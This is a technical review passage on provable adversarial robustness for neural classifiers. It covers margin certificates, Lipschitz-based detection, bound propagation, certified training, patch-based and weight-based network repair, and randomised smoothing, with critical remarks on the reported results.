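Some changes to an image can exceed any small norm budget and still leave the object obvious. Rotating or shifting a photograph alters most of its pixel values, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that such changes fool even state-of-the-art networks. It also cites an attack that changes an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness, and that can reduce a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling changes it wasn't trained on, as Song and colleagues found with random noise on handwritten digits.

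## Repairs and guarantees that can be proved

A failed attack may simply have missed an adversarial example. A certificate removes this doubt because it covers every change within the budget at once, including changes that no attack has tried. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines what a certificate for an input $x$ has to prove:

$$\text{for all } x': \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_k f_k(x') = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

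In other words, every input within ε of $x$ gets the same answer as $x$.

A certificate does not show that the answer is right, since a network that labeled every image a cat would receive one for every image. Researchers therefore report verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

### The margin certificate

The simplest certificate needs two numbers. Let $q$ be the logit margin, and suppose that the margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance. After a change $\delta$, the margin is at least

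$$q - L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

which is positive as long as the change is smaller than $q/L$. With $q = 2$ and $L = 4$, the certified radius is 0.5. A change of length 0.4, for example, can lower the margin by at most 1.6, so the correct class still leads by at least 0.4.

DeepFool's first step also divides a score gap by a slope, but it uses the slope at the image, and the scores may change faster a little further away. The certificate uses an upper limit on the slope everywhere, so its radius may be shorter than the distance to the decision boundary but never longer.

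Finding a useful $L$, known as a Lipschitz constant, is difficult. One valid method is to calculate the most that each layer can stretch a change and multiply the results. If each of ten layers can double the length of a change, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 2 certifies a radius of only about 0.002. The true radius is probably much larger, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change by their maximum amounts. Some networks are designed to keep $L$ small, but they lose accuracy on clean inputs.

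### Certified detection

The same limit also bounds how far the wrong class can lead in an adversarial example. With $L = 4$ and a budget of 0.1, an attack can lower the margin by at most 0.4. The correct class was ahead at the start, so the wrong class's lead over it must be less than 0.4 after the attack. A system that refuses every input whose top class leads by less than 0.4 therefore refuses every adversarial example within the budget, whatever attack produced it. Yousefzadeh's feature-space rule had no such proof. The 0.4 threshold also makes the system refuse unaltered images with a smaller lead.

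In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this bound to build a detector. They first applied it to SortNet, a network whose design fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector rejected every successful adversarial example. It also rejected 10.5% of unaltered images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5.

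They report that SortNet's own certificate does worse, with 59.0% false alarms at 0.3 when the system refuses every image whose certified radius is below the budget. But the two rules are algebraically the same with the same constants. Zhang and colleagues multiply $L$ by √2, because they assume a limit on the whole list of scores and two scores can move in opposite directions. SortNet was built for L∞ changes, where the factor is 2. A difference in this factor could explain the lower false-alarm rate but would also cast doubt on the proof.

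For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful global $L$, so the detector estimates one for each input $z$. It runs its own ten-step attack on $z$ within the budget to get $z'$, and measures both margins for the class that the network gave $z$:

$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{refuse if} \quad q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt2\, L'\, \varepsilon$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives $q(z') \le 0$, so the detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack changes the answer or produces a tie. A second version rejects all these inputs and sometimes a few more. The method makes sense because an adversarial example always lies near a point with a different answer, since the original image is one. The detector only has to find that image or another such point.

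The table gives the false-alarm rates of the second version, which caught at least 99% of the successful adversarial examples in every case shown.

| Network | L2 budget 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% |

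Most false alarms are ordinary images that lie within the perturbation budget of a decision boundary. The detector rejects inputs near the boundary without moving it, which is why adversarial training helps so much. With an L∞ budget of only 2/255, the false-alarm rate on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 90.5%.

Zhang and colleagues describe 62% to 83% of the adversarial examples for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network as both refused and formally certified. But checking their condition for a certificate requires the original image. An experimenter can do this afterwards, but a deployed system doesn't have the original, so it can't determine which of its refusals are certified.

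They also tried an attack that makes the wrong class lead by as much as possible. None of its examples got past the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% of attacks succeeded on ImageNet. A harder test would be an attack designed to make the detector's ten-step search fail.

### Bounding the scores over a whole region

A verifier can follow a whole region of inputs through the network instead of relying on one constant. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the lowest and highest value that each internal number could take. It is fast but does not track how the numbers depend on one another.

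Suppose an input $x$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, two neurons both copy it, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first neuron minus the second. The margin is always 0.5, so the network is robust here. IBP fails to prove this because it treats the neurons as independent. It allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1, so it can only guarantee that the margin is at least −0.5. DeepPoly, a more precise verifier, keeps a linear formula for each neuron, so the $x$ terms cancel and it can prove the correct margin.

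Exact verification is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Branch-and-bound verifiers split any region they cannot decide and analyze each part separately, which gives tighter bounds but takes much longer.

### Training on an attack and a bound

Adversarially trained networks usually take too long to verify. Training on the IBP bound makes verification easy but lowers clean accuracy, because the network must also classify correctly for combinations of activation values that no input can produce.

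De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mix the two. Let $z$ be the list of margins by which the correct class leads each rival. Their method CC-IBP minimises

$$L\big(-\big[(1-\alpha)\, z(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{z}(x)\big],\; y\big)$$

where $L$ is again the loss, $z(x_{\text{adv}})$ holds the margins at the point an attack found, and $\underline{z}(x)$ holds the lowest margins that IBP allows anywhere in the region. This is a convex combination of scores, not of inputs, so no blended image is involved. Suppose the attack leaves "cat" 1.5 ahead of "dog", while IBP guarantees only −3. The true worst case lies somewhere between them. With α = 0.5, training uses a margin of −0.75, and with α = 0.01 it uses 1.455.

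Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP training. A higher α generally makes the network easier to verify with bounds that take little compute, but reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best balance came from an α near 0.01 for a budget of 2/255 and near 0.5 for 8/255, where branch-and-bound is less effective and the network has to be easier to verify. Two other versions, which mix the losses or their logarithms, gave similar results.

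Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then verified accuracy under L∞ changes. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | IBP alone | SortNet | CC-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% / 56.18% | 67.72% / 56.94% | 80.09% / 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.40% / 19.92% | 25.69% / 18.18% | 38.61% / 26.39% |
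| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 15.96% / 6.13% | 14.79% / 9.54% | 19.62% / 11.87% |

Mixing helped most at small budgets. At 8/255 it barely improved on IBP's verified accuracy, and SortNet did better on both measures. The CC-IBP figures are slightly inflated because De Palma and colleagues followed the custom of choosing α on the test images. The RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, but has no proof of robustness. The title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* suggests that certified robustness can also vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

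The best network did not come from the α that brought the loss closest to the true worst case, which De Palma and colleagues estimated with branch-and-bound. With the best settings of α, the loss overestimated the worst case at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

### Patching one region at a time

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a method that repairs an existing network, whereas certified training builds a new one. PatchPro starts from an adversarial example made from an image $x_i$ within an L∞ radius $r$. The example shows that the network does not give the same answer throughout the box of inputs within $r$ of $x_i$, so PatchPro takes that box as the region to repair.

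It leaves the original network $N$ unchanged and adds a small network $P_i$, the patch, which is active only inside the box:

$$F(x) = N(x) + P_i(x)$$

To train the patch, DeepPoly computes a linear upper limit on each rival's lead over the correct class $y$, valid throughout the box:

$$F_k(x) - F_y(x) \le a_k \cdot x + b_k$$

The right-hand side is easy to maximize because each input number can be set separately to whichever end of its range gives the higher value. The loss adds up these maximums for all rivals, counting negative ones as zero. When the loss reaches zero, no rival can outscore the correct class anywhere in the box, and the repair is proved. If "dog" could outscore "cat" by up to 1.2, a patch that added 1.3 to the "cat" score throughout the box would lower that limit to −0.1 and complete the proof.

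If training stalls, PatchPro cuts the box in two along the input that contributes most to the loss and trains the patch on both halves. It stops after 25 rounds, and any box whose loss is still above zero has no guarantee.

In tests on three handwritten-digit networks, PatchPro fixed every adversarial example, repairing 50 to 1,000 at a time with box radii of up to 0.3. Clean accuracy did not fall, and AutoAttack found no errors in the repaired boxes. PRDNN, an earlier method with proofs, also fixed every given example, but it changes the network's own weights and lowered clean accuracy by up to 77 points. PatchPro also repaired all 35 faulty networks from ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in about 21 seconds each.

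These proofs are sound, but they establish only a modest result. Each patch is built for a known box with a known correct label, so it can succeed by adding a large constant to that label's score. A table of the boxes and their labels would give the same guarantee. When Chi and colleagues used a single patch for all the boxes on CIFAR-10, it fixed only 8% to 18% of the examples.

### Why large networks lose the proof

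DeepPoly's limits become too loose after many layers, so for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet PatchPro works in the feature space near the end of the network. A guarantee for the whole pixel box would require a region containing the features of every image in it, but computing one takes too long. PatchPro instead attacks the network inside the pixel box, collects the features of the altered images and draws the smallest box around them. If one feature ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in these samples, an untried image in the pixel box might still produce 1.1. A proof for the feature box would not cover that image, so the repair has no guarantee for the pixel box.

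The reported results on large networks are still suspiciously perfect. PatchPro's accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 test set was 93.4% for one network and 88.3% for another, exactly the same as their clean accuracies. The first figure is almost 20 points above the RobustBench leader.

The explanation is that, for images outside the repaired boxes, PatchPro chooses patches using the original network's prediction for the unaltered image. It switches on all the patches for that class and keeps them on while AutoAttack alters the image. In practice, PatchPro would receive only the altered image. If the original network misclassified that image as a dog, PatchPro would switch on the "dog" patches and reinforce the mistake. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such inputs and recover their correct class, but they did not test the combination.

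### Changing the weights with guarantees

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs transformer networks for text, including sentiment classifiers, by changing the weights of the second-to-last layer. Earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the last layer. With two classes and 768 features, the last layer has 1,536 weights, too few to satisfy many requirements at once, while the second-to-last layer would have about 590,000.

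WARP looks for the smallest weight change that gives each faulty text a required positive margin and keeps the margins of a chosen set of correctly classified texts above a minimum. It approximates the network's response to a weight change as linear, which makes the search a convex problem. It solves this problem, updates the weights and repeats. Because the approximation can be wrong, WARP finishes by checking the margins on the real network.

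The faulty texts came from a collection of attacked sentences, some from film reviews. On two transformers, WARP corrected all of these texts and kept all the protected answers. It beat ordinary retraining methods by up to 18.8 points on new attacks. Retraining the full layer also corrected every faulty text but did worst on new attacks, so correcting those texts is weak evidence that a method will work on others.

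WARP also uses the margin certificate to give each repaired text a radius. This radius applies to the vector entering the repaired layer, not to the words. Replacing one word can move the vector by an unknown amount because nothing limits the sensitivity of the earlier layers, so a repaired text has no guarantee against a change of wording.

Other recent work shows why provable repair is hard to scale. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most $k$ weights can make a network meet a requirement on every permitted input. Verification only has to cover all permitted inputs, while repair also has to search for weights. Many tools search over continuous weights and then round them, so the proof has to hold for the rounded weights. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs networks that steer a system over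 time, again with small local patches. According to the paper, an unsafe controller may need many patches, and scaling to higher-dimensional systems is the most important challenge.

Repairs without proofs are easier to apply to large networks. *DeepProv* (2025) raised a digit network's accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8% by changing its first layer, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. *Vulnerable point detection and repair against adversarial attacks for convolutional neural networks* (2023) also reports experimental gains. All the doubts about attack-based testing apply to such results.

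### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks without analysing their layers. Like the defence that OptMargin fooled, it takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, but it comes with a proof. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins with probability at least $p$, no L2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. The system estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Each answer also takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network.

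Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, which makes $p$ small. One remedy is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DE-CROP*, trained one with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used points near the boundary to make up for the missing data. For each image they made an adversarial example, then searched for another image with scores between those of the original and the adversarial example. They trained the denoiser so that noisy versions of both produced the same scores as the original.

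The table shows the share of test images classified correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the given value. Each row adds to the one above.

| Denoiser trained on | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 29.8% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial examples added | 31.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Interpolated images added | 48.8% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Overall feature distributions matched | 57.6% | 27.2% | 9.2% |

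Nayak and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples alone did not improve certified robustness. It improved when they also added images interpolated between the original images and the adversarial examples, although they did not test the interpolated images without the adversarial examples. Ordinary mixup made the denoiser slightly worse.

Even the best denoiser certified only 27.2% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25. Because an L∞ attack can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that radius covers L∞ changes of only about 1.2/255, roughly a seventh of the usual limit. The certificate does not cover larger changes, such as a slight rotation.
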